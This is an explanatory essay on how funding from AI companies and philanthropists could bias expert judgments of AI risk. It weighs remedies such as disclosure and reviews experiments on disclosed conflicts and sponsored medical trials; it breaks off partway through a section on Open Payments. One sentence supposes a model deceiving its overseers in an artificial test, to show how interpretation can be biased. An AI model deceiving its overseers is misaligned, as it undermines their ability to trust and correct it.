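# Remedies for funding bias in expert opinion on AI risk

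## How funding could bias expert opinion on AI risk, and four remedies

Governments, journalists and investors ask experts how dangerous advanced AI may become, including whether criminals will use it to build weapons or break into computer networks, whether its developers could lose control of it, and how soon. Most people who know enough to answer get their income from a few sources. Many work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. A few philanthropists fund many others. Some work for universities, institutes or government bodies that need the companies' cooperation to study the newest models. All of these arrangements give experts some reason, unrelated to the evidence, to prefer one conclusion to another.

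People in medicine, psychology and policy research faced this problem earlier and have tried four remedies: disclosing financial ties, separating the money from the findings, spreading funding over more sources, and having researchers who disagree run a study together. Whether any of these would help with AI risk depends first on how a financial tie could affect an expert's judgment.

### What a conflict of interest is

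*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, published in 2009 by the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body within the National Academies, defines a conflict of interest as a situation that makes it more likely that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the profession exists to serve, such as valid research or the welfare of patients. For an expert on AI risk, it is an accurate account of the danger. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest. The Institute's committee put money first because outsiders can count it and so regulate it more fairly, not because it thought money more corrupting than ambition.

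A conflict of interest is a feature of a person's situation, so it exists whether or not it influences their judgment. A salaried researcher who declares her employer's new model safe has a conflict of interest even if the model is safe. The committee argued against investigating motives case by case because outsiders usually cannot tell what motivated a person, and a serious attempt to find out would invade that person's privacy. It also disagreed with experts who ask people to judge the work and ignore the finances, because many people who rely on a professional judgment cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done.

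A difference of opinion between academic and industry experts is weak evidence of funding bias. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Salaries could explain the gap, but people who trust the companies may also be more likely to take jobs there, or insiders may see safeguards that academics don't. The two groups had similar confidence in government, which makes it less likely that academics simply distrust institutions more. The survey cannot otherwise separate these explanations, and its unweighted answers describe only the people who replied.

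Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies committee judged how likely undue influence is by the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the expert has. It judged the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the expert is. An AI company employee who owns shares and publishes a forecast about catastrophe has a serious conflict by nearly all these criteria, but that is not evidence for or against the forecast.

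### The ties an expert may have

A neighbouring field already has a list of ties that researchers should declare. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 items to report, each backed by more than two thirds of the votes of an expert panel. The last item covers competing interests, and its full wording appears in the completed checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Under this item, researchers should declare research funding from a company with a stake in language models, joint research with such a company, free computing or model access, present and past affiliations, shares, and relatives on the payroll, whether or not they believe the ties made any difference. In the psychophysics paper, one author declared a job at the bank NatWest, and another declared a Swiss public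 grant that had paid about $70 for access to models.

Experts on AI risk often have more at stake. A salaried expert depends on one employer for their whole income, and that employer often has a say over what they may publish. Equity can be worth more than the salary, and the Institute of Medicine's committee singled out shares in small companies because a single result can multiply their value. A company can also use equity to discourage people from criticizing it. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

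The committee is less concerned about grants when a university receives the money and reviews the terms, and more concerned when the support lasts for years. Consultancy fees go directly to the expert. Free computing matters because few universities can afford the machines needed for research on large models. Access to unreleased models is even harder to replace, because only the developer can grant it and the developer can withdraw it. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company, depend entirely on this access.

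The hope of a future industry job could also bias an expert's opinion, and a declaration form is unlikely to reveal it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). One of them, an executive at an advocacy group, thought there were few credible leaders on AI policy who had no industry affiliation and would not look for an industry job after a period in government.

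It is hard to say how common such ties are among AI risk experts, but research on social media, which involves some of the same companies, gives some idea. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for authors who had recently received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About half the papers (49%) had at least one such author, though only 21% of authors had a tie. The top tenth of authors had 79% of all the years of company support, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

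### How a tie could change what experts say

Almost none of the ways funding can bias expert opinion require dishonesty. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several that worked for the tobacco, oil and soft drink industries, and expect to see them again in technology.

Funding can first introduce bias through the choice of question. Coca-Cola paid for sound research on obesity and lack of exercise, which drew attention away from sugar. The 2026 study of social media papers found a similar pattern, with industry-tied researchers over-represented in work on why users share misinformation and scarce in work on how platforms behave. The study could not show that the money caused the difference, since companies may cooperate with people who already study users. In AI, a company could favour research on criminals who misuse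 models over research on its own design choices. A philanthropist who worries about extinction could likewise draw researchers away from questions about jobs or surveillance.

Funding could also bias how studies are designed. When Twitter (now X) tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured the drop in engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The notes did reduce engagement, but they would have looked much less useful if the researchers had measured total sharing. Tests of AI models leave at least as much room for bias, because somebody must decide which dangerous tasks to try, how much effort to put into getting the model to do them, and what score should cause alarm.

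Interpretation leaves even more room for bias. Suppose a model deceives its overseers in an artificial test. Researchers could reasonably see this as an early warning or as a quirk of the test. In close calls like this, a preference can influence a researcher's judgment without the researcher noticing. The National Academies committee cited social science research in which even small gifts seemed to sway decisions.

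Silence is harder for outsiders to detect. Technology companies bind their scientists with confidentiality agreements and decide which of their results to publish. As an example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named companies' control of information as an important channel of influence. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

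Funders can bias a field through selection, without changing anyone's mind. A funder supports people whose views or methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. They publish more, win promotion, and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". A former congressional staffer described it to Wei and colleagues as supporting people whose sincere commitments happen to match the company's, so the company doesn't have to pay anyone to change their views. Hiring can work the same way. Selection is probably the hardest kind of funding bias to fix, because a field as a whole can be biased even when every expert in it is honest.

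### Suspicions that point in opposite directions

People who agree that money distorts opinion on AI risk disagree about the direction. One camp holds that company money leads experts to understate the danger. Most of the people whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and ten of the 17 interviews touched on influence through academia. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The interviewers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own view is missing. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of large AI events and, by the count in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, found 27 established patterns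 of corporate influence, with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Press reports can show that companies try to influence policy, but not how far any expert's judgment moved as a result.

A second camp suspects the companies of exaggerating the risk. Astral Codex Ten describes three versions of this charge in a 2026 post written to rebut it. Talk of extinction may be advertising, because it makes AI systems sound powerful enough to handle office work. It may distract from present harms such as plagiarism. Or it may persuade lawmakers that only a few large companies can be trusted with the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) contains a more careful version of the last charge, in which anxious lawmakers act in haste, lack expertise, and take advice from dominant companies that have a stake in the outcome.

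The blog replies partly that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman discussed the dangers of superintelligence before they ran AI companies. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating them in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival ten months before he started OpenAI. The blog also points to people outside the companies, citing a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

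The dates are strong evidence against the idea that company leaders invented the fear to sell products, but weaker evidence against the milder suspicion that a company finds a sincere fear useful and amplifies it. The accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture, and the blog points out that Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

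The third suspicion is that philanthropy biases expert opinion towards alarm. Some of the most alarmed independent experts left AI companies to found nonprofits, which need donors. A donor who funds safety research because catastrophe seems likely may find applicants who agree more convincing. An expert who decides that the risk is small gives donors a reason to stop funding his own programme. This is the same selection effect with a different funder. The best evidence against this suspicion is the same survey of conference authors, most of whom presumably do not depend on safety grants.

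All three suspicions could be true of different people at the same time. The errors would not necessarily cancel out, because opposite biases may differ in size.

### The four remedies

Disclosure means telling an audience, an editor or a committee about a conflict of interest without removing it, so that they can discount what the expert says. To do this, they need to know roughly how much to discount and in which direction, and with AI risk even the direction is disputed. On learning that a speaker works for Anthropic, one reader would adjust the speaker's estimate of the danger upwards and another downwards. Experts also often fail to disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than half of the social media papers with traceable ties declared them.

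Separation is meant to cut the link between funding and expert judgment. The simplest form is recusal, in which the expert stands aside from a decision or a piece of work. Under a firewall, the funder pays but cannot choose the researchers, shape the design or control publication. Pooled funding puts money from several sources into one fund, whose managers decide whom to pay. A levy requires an industry to contribute but gives it no control over the research or services it pays for. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, though strong critics of company influence, reject an absolute firewall between industry and academia because academics would lose access to data they cannot get elsewhere.

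Diversified funding keeps experts' financial ties to funders but makes the experts less dependent on any one funder. An institute with several funders who want different things can risk annoying one of them. This protection depends on the funders having different interests, so five donors with the same outlook may offer little more protection than one.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for each side. The method assumes that everyone has some bias, and it directly addresses bias in study design and interpretation because each side has a reason to notice choices that favor the other. It does not address bias in who was hired or which questions went unfunded.

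### Judging whether a remedy worked

Advocates of a remedy can usually point to something that improved, so it helps to separate four tests:

- **Conduct:** did experts behave differently, for instance by refusing a payment, standing aside or publishing an unwelcome result?
- **Findings:** did the content of the research or advice change?
- **Accuracy:** did the audience end up with a more accurate judgment?
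- **Trust:** did people trust the experts more, or less?

The first two tests correspond to the integrity of professional judgment and the last to public confidence. The National Academies committee named these as the two purposes of any conflict-of-interest policy. The third test is included because a remedy can appear to do well on the other three while the public remains badly informed. Trust is the hardest result to interpret, because more trust is a gain only if the experts deserve it, and a remedy that makes people suspicious has worked if their suspicion is justified.

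### What may not carry over to AI

Remedies for funding bias that work in other fields may not work for AI risk, which has few experts and few funders. A strict recusal rule might leave a committee without anyone who understands the subject. Safety research in particular relies on a small number of large donors, so an institute that wants to diversify its funding may not find anyone else to ask.

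The companies also hold much of the evidence. Nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without its permission, whereas independent doctors can usually test a drug once it is on sale. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several of the specialists interviewed doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, though the companies had data on real use at a scale that academics could not match.

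Finally, nobody can check the forecasts soon. A drug trial produces results within a few years, but a forecast that gives catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 will go unchecked for decades, and even then neither outcome would prove it wrong. Experts therefore have wide discretion and answer to almost no one for their errors, two of the conditions under which the Institute of Medicine's committee considered a conflict most serious. The delay also makes the test of accuracy hard to apply, because researchers can find out whether a remedy changed opinion about AI risk long before they can find out whether it made that opinion more accurate.

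## Laboratory experiments on disclosure: when advisers declare a conflict

In a laboratory, researchers can ask about values they already know, so they don't have to wait decades to learn whether an expert's audience was right. In a typical experiment on disclosure, one person advises another and earns more if the other person gets the answer wrong. Some advisers have to disclose this and others don't. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment that many later ones respond to. They found that disclosure made advice more biased and that recipients did not discount it enough.

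### Coins in a jar

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. In each of six rounds, the advisers took turns examining a jar of coins up close and then wrote down a suggested value. They knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The estimators did not know this range and saw the jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. Each estimator received one adviser's suggestion at random and then wrote down a guess.

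Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. Their pay fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, and they earned nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they also wanted an accurate guess. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, from $1 for a guess just over 50 cents too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. Some of these conflicted advisers had their incentive disclosed to the estimator in a line of large bold type under their suggestion, which stated that their pay depended on how high the guess was. The other conflicted advisers kept their incentive secret.

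All the advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned up to $2 if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they told the estimators. The averages, for jars that held $18.16 on average, were as follows.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
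| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

An average jar holds $18.16. Under disclosure, the adviser privately thinks it holds about $17 but suggests $24.16. The estimator reads the warning, subtracts about $6, and guesses $18.14, two cents below the true value.

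Individual guesses were typically less accurate with disclosure, even though the average guess makes disclosure look successful. High and low guesses cancel out in an average, so two estimators who guess $11.50 and $24.80 for an $18.16 jar are almost exactly right on average, but both earn nothing. The typical guess was off by $6.69 with disclosure, compared with $5.14 when estimators knew nothing about the conflict. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

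The average guess was close to the truth because people undervalue jars of coins. Even advisers with no conflict, who could inspect the jars closely, estimated the most valuable one at $18.39 on average, although it held $27.06. An inflated suggestion could therefore be closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. This probably explains why a secret conflict cost the estimators almost nothing. The researchers also recalculated the results as if each jar were worth what the advisers without a conflict had thought. By this measure, estimators earned $1.89 when the conflict was secret and $1.42 when advisers disclosed it, a significant difference. With the true values, the difference in earnings was just short of significant (p = 0.052).

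### House prices in Pittsburgh

The researchers then chose a task that people are better at. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments, the main one about house prices. Cain's dissertation describes a version with 261 participants, who estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. The true prices ranged from $175,000 to just over $200,000. Estimators received a photograph, a map and basic facts such as the number of rooms. Advisers also saw the houses' tax valuations and the recent sale prices of similar homes nearby.

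Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose a reputation. In the last two rounds, everyone learned the true price of the previous house. Advisers with a conflict earned most when the estimator guessed at least $50,000 too high. Those who had to disclose the conflict copied a sentence by hand, directly under their suggestion, that explained how they were paid.

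Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, whether or not they disclosed their incentives. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested $236,138, and those who disclosed theirs suggested $255,394. Both groups with a conflict privately valued the houses at between $203,000 and $204,000.

Estimators responded to the warning by taking about $25,600 off the advice, compared with $11,200 when they did not know about the conflict. But the advice was about $19,300 higher when the conflict was disclosed, so the extra discount of about $14,400 was too small to offset the increase. The average guess rose from $221,209 to $229,605, a difference that could have been due to chance. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, which was statistically significant. Estimators whose advisers had no conflict earned $1.86.

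Feedback made no measurable difference in either experiment, though Cain warns that a few rounds may not be enough for people to learn how much the advice affects them.

### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the audience to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate, much as a seller raises the asking price before haggling. In moral licensing, the adviser feels less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, and so is less restrained by concern for them.

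Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing both predict higher suggestions, so the coin and house results cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters for experts because many scientists would consider calculated exaggeration dishonest, but moral licensing could affect even a scientist who means well. She might, for instance, declare her employer at the start of a talk and then take less care over her caveats.

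Audiences fail to discount enough for a different reason. To correct for a conflict, listeners have to estimate how far it has shifted the advice and then undo the shift. Cain argues that most people get the first step wrong because they think conflicts lead to deliberate lies, so they see little to correct if the adviser seems honest. The second step is hard because a number continues to influence people after they have decided to ignore it, an effect called anchoring.

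Cain and Moore tested whether a warning could stop anchoring. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. Each student first said whether the answer was above or below a suggested figure, which was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, a second that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and a third that it was random. A fourth group saw a vague notice like those in financial brochures. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

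### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they trust less. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public at a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries and then rolled a die for a prize. Lottery A had much better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it. Choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they did not need the adviser's knowledge.

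Most advisers had a conflict, because they got a roll of the die themselves only if the chooser picked lottery B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this on the form they handed to the chooser. All the advisers then watched the chooser decide.

The share of choosers who picked the worse lottery was 42% when advisers hid the conflict and 76% when they disclosed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict were less pleased with their choice. If their adviser had recommended lottery B, they were also less likely to believe that the adviser had put their interests first, and they felt more uncomfortable turning the recommendation down. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the beggars whom people cross the street to avoid. The chooser takes the disclosure, which the adviser means as a warning, as a request for a favour that is hard to refuse face to face.

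The prizes were small, so choosers may not have minded losing a little to please a stranger. To check this, the researchers ran the experiment again with 124 people, mostly students, and made the better lottery worth about two and a half times as much. Without disclosure, 30% now picked the worse lottery, but 75% still did with disclosure.

A third experiment, with 144 people, shows how to reduce the pressure. Every chooser learned about the conflict, either from the adviser or from a private note in the chooser's instructions. When the adviser disclosed it, 75% picked the worse lottery, compared with 53% of those who read the note. Trust in the adviser was about the same in both groups, so the note gave the same warning with less pressure. In later experiments, the pressure also fell when choosers could decide in private or change their minds afterwards.

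The first lottery experiment also produced some evidence of moral licensing. When a chooser picked lottery B, the adviser could privately choose either lottery for their own roll. 33% of the advisers who had hidden their conflict took the better lottery, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers who hid the conflict stuck with lottery B to convince themselves that their advice had been fair, while those who disclosed it had no such need. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

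People may also follow advice because they don't want to offend the adviser. If a patient turns down a treatment after the doctor has disclosed a payment, the refusal could look like an accusation. Psychologists call this worry insinuation anxiety. Cain and Banker (2020) explain in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that people are less likely to give in if they can refuse quietly or give another reason for refusing.

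The researchers who ran the lottery experiments also tested this worry by asking 112 people to imagine being patients while they listened to a recorded doctor recommend a clinical trial. Some also heard him say that the drug's manufacturer would pay him a referral fee. These listeners trusted him less (an average of 3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.02 for the others), but worried more that refusing would suggest they thought he was biased (3.13 compared with 2.41). They were about as willing to follow his advice as the other listeners, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out. In further experiments, the worry persisted when the law required the disclosure and eased when someone other than the doctor made it.

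### What the replication reproduced

Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price experiment, with slight changes to the estimators' part. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists her study as the only replication on record of the 2011 paper and classifies it as successful.

That verdict is right about the advisers, who again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. The results for the estimators were much weaker. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made them guess higher, discount the advice more or become less accurate, and noted that the original paper had also found little support for these effects. She found that estimators earned less under disclosure only when she combined her data with the original data. The harm to estimators therefore seems to be real but small enough for a single experiment to miss.

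Sah had written several papers with Loewenstein and Cain, so Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt, who took no part in the original work, provide a more independent check. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (2010), they also found that disclosure could make advice more biased, at least at first.

### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict the researchers gave them. Real advisers often can, as when a doctor refuses a drug company's gifts or an academic turns down a consultancy. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers have that choice.

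The first experiment tested whether disclosure would again backfire when advisers could not avoid the conflict. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, learned that 409 were filled in, and sent a recommendation to a partner who could see only nine of the dots. The partner earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the true number. The adviser earned $5 if the partner guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. When advisers did not disclose these incentives, their recommendations were 29 too high on average and their partners' guesses were 14 too high. When they did, the recommendations were 92 too high and the guesses 100 too high.

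In the second experiment, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if their partner guessed accurately and $10 if their partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. When the choice was secret, 63% took the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest. When they knew that their partner would learn of their choice, only 33% did. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8. The share of partners who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%, and partners' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

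Money alone does not explain why so many advisers refused the conflict, since those who accepted it earned $3.33 on average and those who refused earned $1.79. Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason. People may give a nobler reason than their real one, but these advisers did give up some money.

Among advisers who accepted the conflict, disclosure did not make advice significantly more biased. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may not apply to people who chose their conflict, because they cannot tell themselves they had no alternative. This explanation is tentative, since only 17 advisers accepted a conflict they had to disclose.

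A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. When disclosure was impossible, 39% of advisers chose to have the conflict, compared with 16% when it was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. The difference between compulsory and voluntary disclosure was not significant. However, whenever an adviser chose not to disclose, their partner received a notice saying so. Newspaper readers get no such notice when an expert doesn't mention a consultancy, so voluntary disclosure would probably work less well outside the laboratory.

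### Reputation, sanctions and professional norms

Other researchers suspected that the original experiments had left out what keeps real advisers honest. When Koch and Schmidt let participants gain experience and advisers build a reputation, the harmful effect of disclosure shrank or even reversed. In an earlier working paper, *Disclosing conflict of interest*, they suggested that the original result might appear only when participants are new to the task. They also found an advantage in not disclosing, which could help advisers build a reputation.

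In another experiment, Church and Kuang let investors punish advisers for bad advice and found that disclosure then reduced bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their setting, so it reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases it where people expect advisers to look after themselves.

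Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these favourable experiments were plainly lying. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay within a very narrow range, and many advisers gave a figure outside it. Feedback after each round exposed the lie, so a disclosed conflict looked especially bad in the next round. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an investor only had to ask for a penalty, and the system automatically punished every bad adviser. Church and Kuang accepted that outside the laboratory it can be hard to tell whether bad advice comes from bias or bad luck.

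Cain and Banker object that in some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better, while the financial advisers had room for doubt. The medical advisers may therefore have been more honest because of the medical setting, or because they had no excuse for giving biased advice. Cain and Banker accept that medical norms reduced deliberate lying in the versions that removed this difference. But they deny that this is evidence about doctors who sincerely believe their own biased advice, which they consider the more common problem.

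The objection is strong against the experiments with feedback and sanctions, which worked because someone could prove the advice wrong. It is weaker against the work on norms, since a reminder of professional duty might also make an honest expert more careful, though none of these studies showed that it does. The objection also applies to some of the evidence that disclosure backfires. The advisers in the first dot experiment knew the exact answer, so they were lying too, although their partners could not tell.

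Cain has a stake in this dispute because he helped run the experiments he is defending. The article declares no conflicts of interest, as is normal for authors without financial ties, but the Institute of Medicine's definition of a secondary interest also includes the wish for recognition. His stake doesn't make his argument wrong, and readers can check most of it against the designs of the experiments.

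### Which findings are firm

The strongest evidence is that advisers who cannot avoid a conflict give more biased advice when they have to disclose it to a stranger, with little risk to their reputation. Researchers found this in experiments with coins, houses and dots, and the replication confirmed it. Given Koch and Schmidt's results, it is much less clear how far this applies to experienced professionals.

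The effect on the audience's accuracy is less certain. Estimators earned less under disclosure in the coin, house and first dot experiments, but the difference in actual payments was significant only in the house experiment. None of these experiments suggests that disclosure protects an audience from an adviser who has no choice about the conflict. At best, the audience discounts the advice more, but the adviser's extra exaggeration offsets the discount.

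The pressure to comply was large and appeared repeatedly, but the evidence comes from one small group of researchers. The finding that advisers give up conflicts they would have to declare has the same limitation. It appeared in two experiments with different kinds of people, which is encouraging, but the sums of money were small and no other team confirmed it in the work described here.

### How an AI expert differs from a laboratory adviser

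An expert who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe is most like the advisers in the coin and house experiments. The expert knows more than the audience, the question allows a wide range of answers, and nobody can prove that a biased answer was a lie. The audience will get no feedback for decades. Long-range forecasts therefore lack the conditions under which reputation and sanctions made disclosure work. A claim that a model will pass a particular test next year is easier to check, so reputation could have more effect there.

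The incentives are less similar. Laboratory advisers earned more each time they misled someone, while an AI company pays its researchers the same salary whether or not a particular reader believes them. Experts therefore have less reason to exaggerate strategically, unless they hold shares whose value depends on public opinion. Moral licensing is the more plausible danger because it does not require experts to calculate what they would gain. Sah's results suggest that it would depend on the setting. A declaration might remind a scientist to be careful at an academic conference but make the scientist less careful at a product launch.

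The laboratory estimators also knew which way to correct, because the disclosure stated that the adviser wanted a high guess. With AI companies, people disagree about which way the funding would bias an expert's opinion. Since the estimators did not correct properly even when they knew the direction, readers who have to guess it will probably do worse.

The pressure to comply should matter little to someone reading an article at home, who can disagree without offending anyone. It could matter to an official who meets the same company scientist every month and needs her help. The experiments suggest an easy precaution for such meetings: the chair could declare the expert's ties, or a briefing note could list them, before the expert speaks.

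Most people encounter experts through articles, talks and posts, where a declaration competes with everything else for their attention. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) studied this situation in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, using one field study and five experiments with blogs. They found that readers can take a disclosure as a sign of expertise, and that it sometimes increases trust, particularly when readers do not stop to think about what it means. A line stating that the author works at a leading AI company could easily have this effect, since the job is also a qualification. Readers of scientific papers may react differently. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested 838 journal reviewers in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*.

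Disclosure may also do harm when the expert is right. Sah and Feiler (2020) point out in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* that research had largely overlooked how disclosure affects the relationship between adviser and recipient when the advice is good. The coin and house experiments could not show this harm, because advisers with a conflict gave bad advice on average. If a company's scientist gives an accurate warning about a new model, and the public ignores it because the scientist declared a conflict, the public is less safe.

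The most hopeful result is that people turn down conflicts they would have to declare, but this applies only to experts who have a choice. Employees cannot give up their salary without leaving the company. An academic may depend on a company's computers or unreleased models for research, and would lose far more by refusing them than the dollar or two that the laboratory advisers gave up. Consultancy fees, paid talks and small shareholdings are easier to refuse. If a disclosure rule persuaded experts to refuse these, it would reduce bias even if the audience never read the declarations.

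## Declared payments in medicine and economics

Doctors and economists who declare a payment have careers to protect, and many have been declaring payments for years, whereas advisers in laboratory experiments play for a few dollars against people they will never meet again. Medicine also has enough research for statisticians to estimate how much a sponsor's money changes published results, which nobody can yet do for AI risk.

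### How sponsored trials differ from others

Drug and device manufacturers pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing sponsored studies with independent ones in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

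Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that the product worked, the first ratio would mean that nearly 64% of sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It had too little data on side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

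Sloppy trials do not seem to explain these results. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of the standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and kept track of them. They did better at concealing who had received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often, so part of the difference comes from how researchers described their findings.

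Cochrane concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists much the same causes as in technology research, from the framing of the question to selective reporting. A company could, for instance, run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. Some of the difference may also arise because companies have good reason to spend their money on the drugs most likely to work, and the ratios alone do not separate this effect from bias.

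More recent trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. But successful trials probably attract more citations, and this comparison includes no trials without industry money.

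The bias also seems to depend on how much freedom researchers have. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) combined 53 medical papers on sponsorship in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. Their estimates imply that if half of independent studies favour a product, so do 56% of sponsored randomised trials, 67% of sponsored cost-effectiveness studies and 96% of sponsored observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened to patients without assigning treatments. The 96% figure is extreme enough to treat with caution, but the order makes sense because researchers normally register a randomised trial's methods in advance. Assessments of AI risk have few agreed methods, so in this respect they are more like observational studies than drug trials.

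### Author declarations and Open Payments

Medicine has two systems for disclosing payments. In one, researchers declare their financial ties to the journal publishing their work. More than 5,400 journals use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list support for the work itself and financial relationships over the previous three years, including consultancies, shares, paid lectures and travel. Readers see the declarations alongside the article. The system relies on authors to remember their ties and report them honestly.

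The other system, Open Payments, relies on the companies that pay to report their payments. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010, requires manufacturers of drugs and medical devices to report every year what they pay physicians and teaching hospitals. The government publishes the reports in a searchable database. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) puts drug companies' promotional gifts to US physicians at $3.6 billion in 2019.

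### What publishing the payments changed

Supporters of Open Payments could hope that companies would pay doctors less, that doctors would prescribe differently, and that patients would choose their doctors with more care.

In the working-paper version of their study, Guo and colleagues found that national disclosure caused no significant change, on average, in payments to doctors. Payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. The most popular doctors continued to collect high consulting and speaking fees, possibly because they had the most to lose by refusing.

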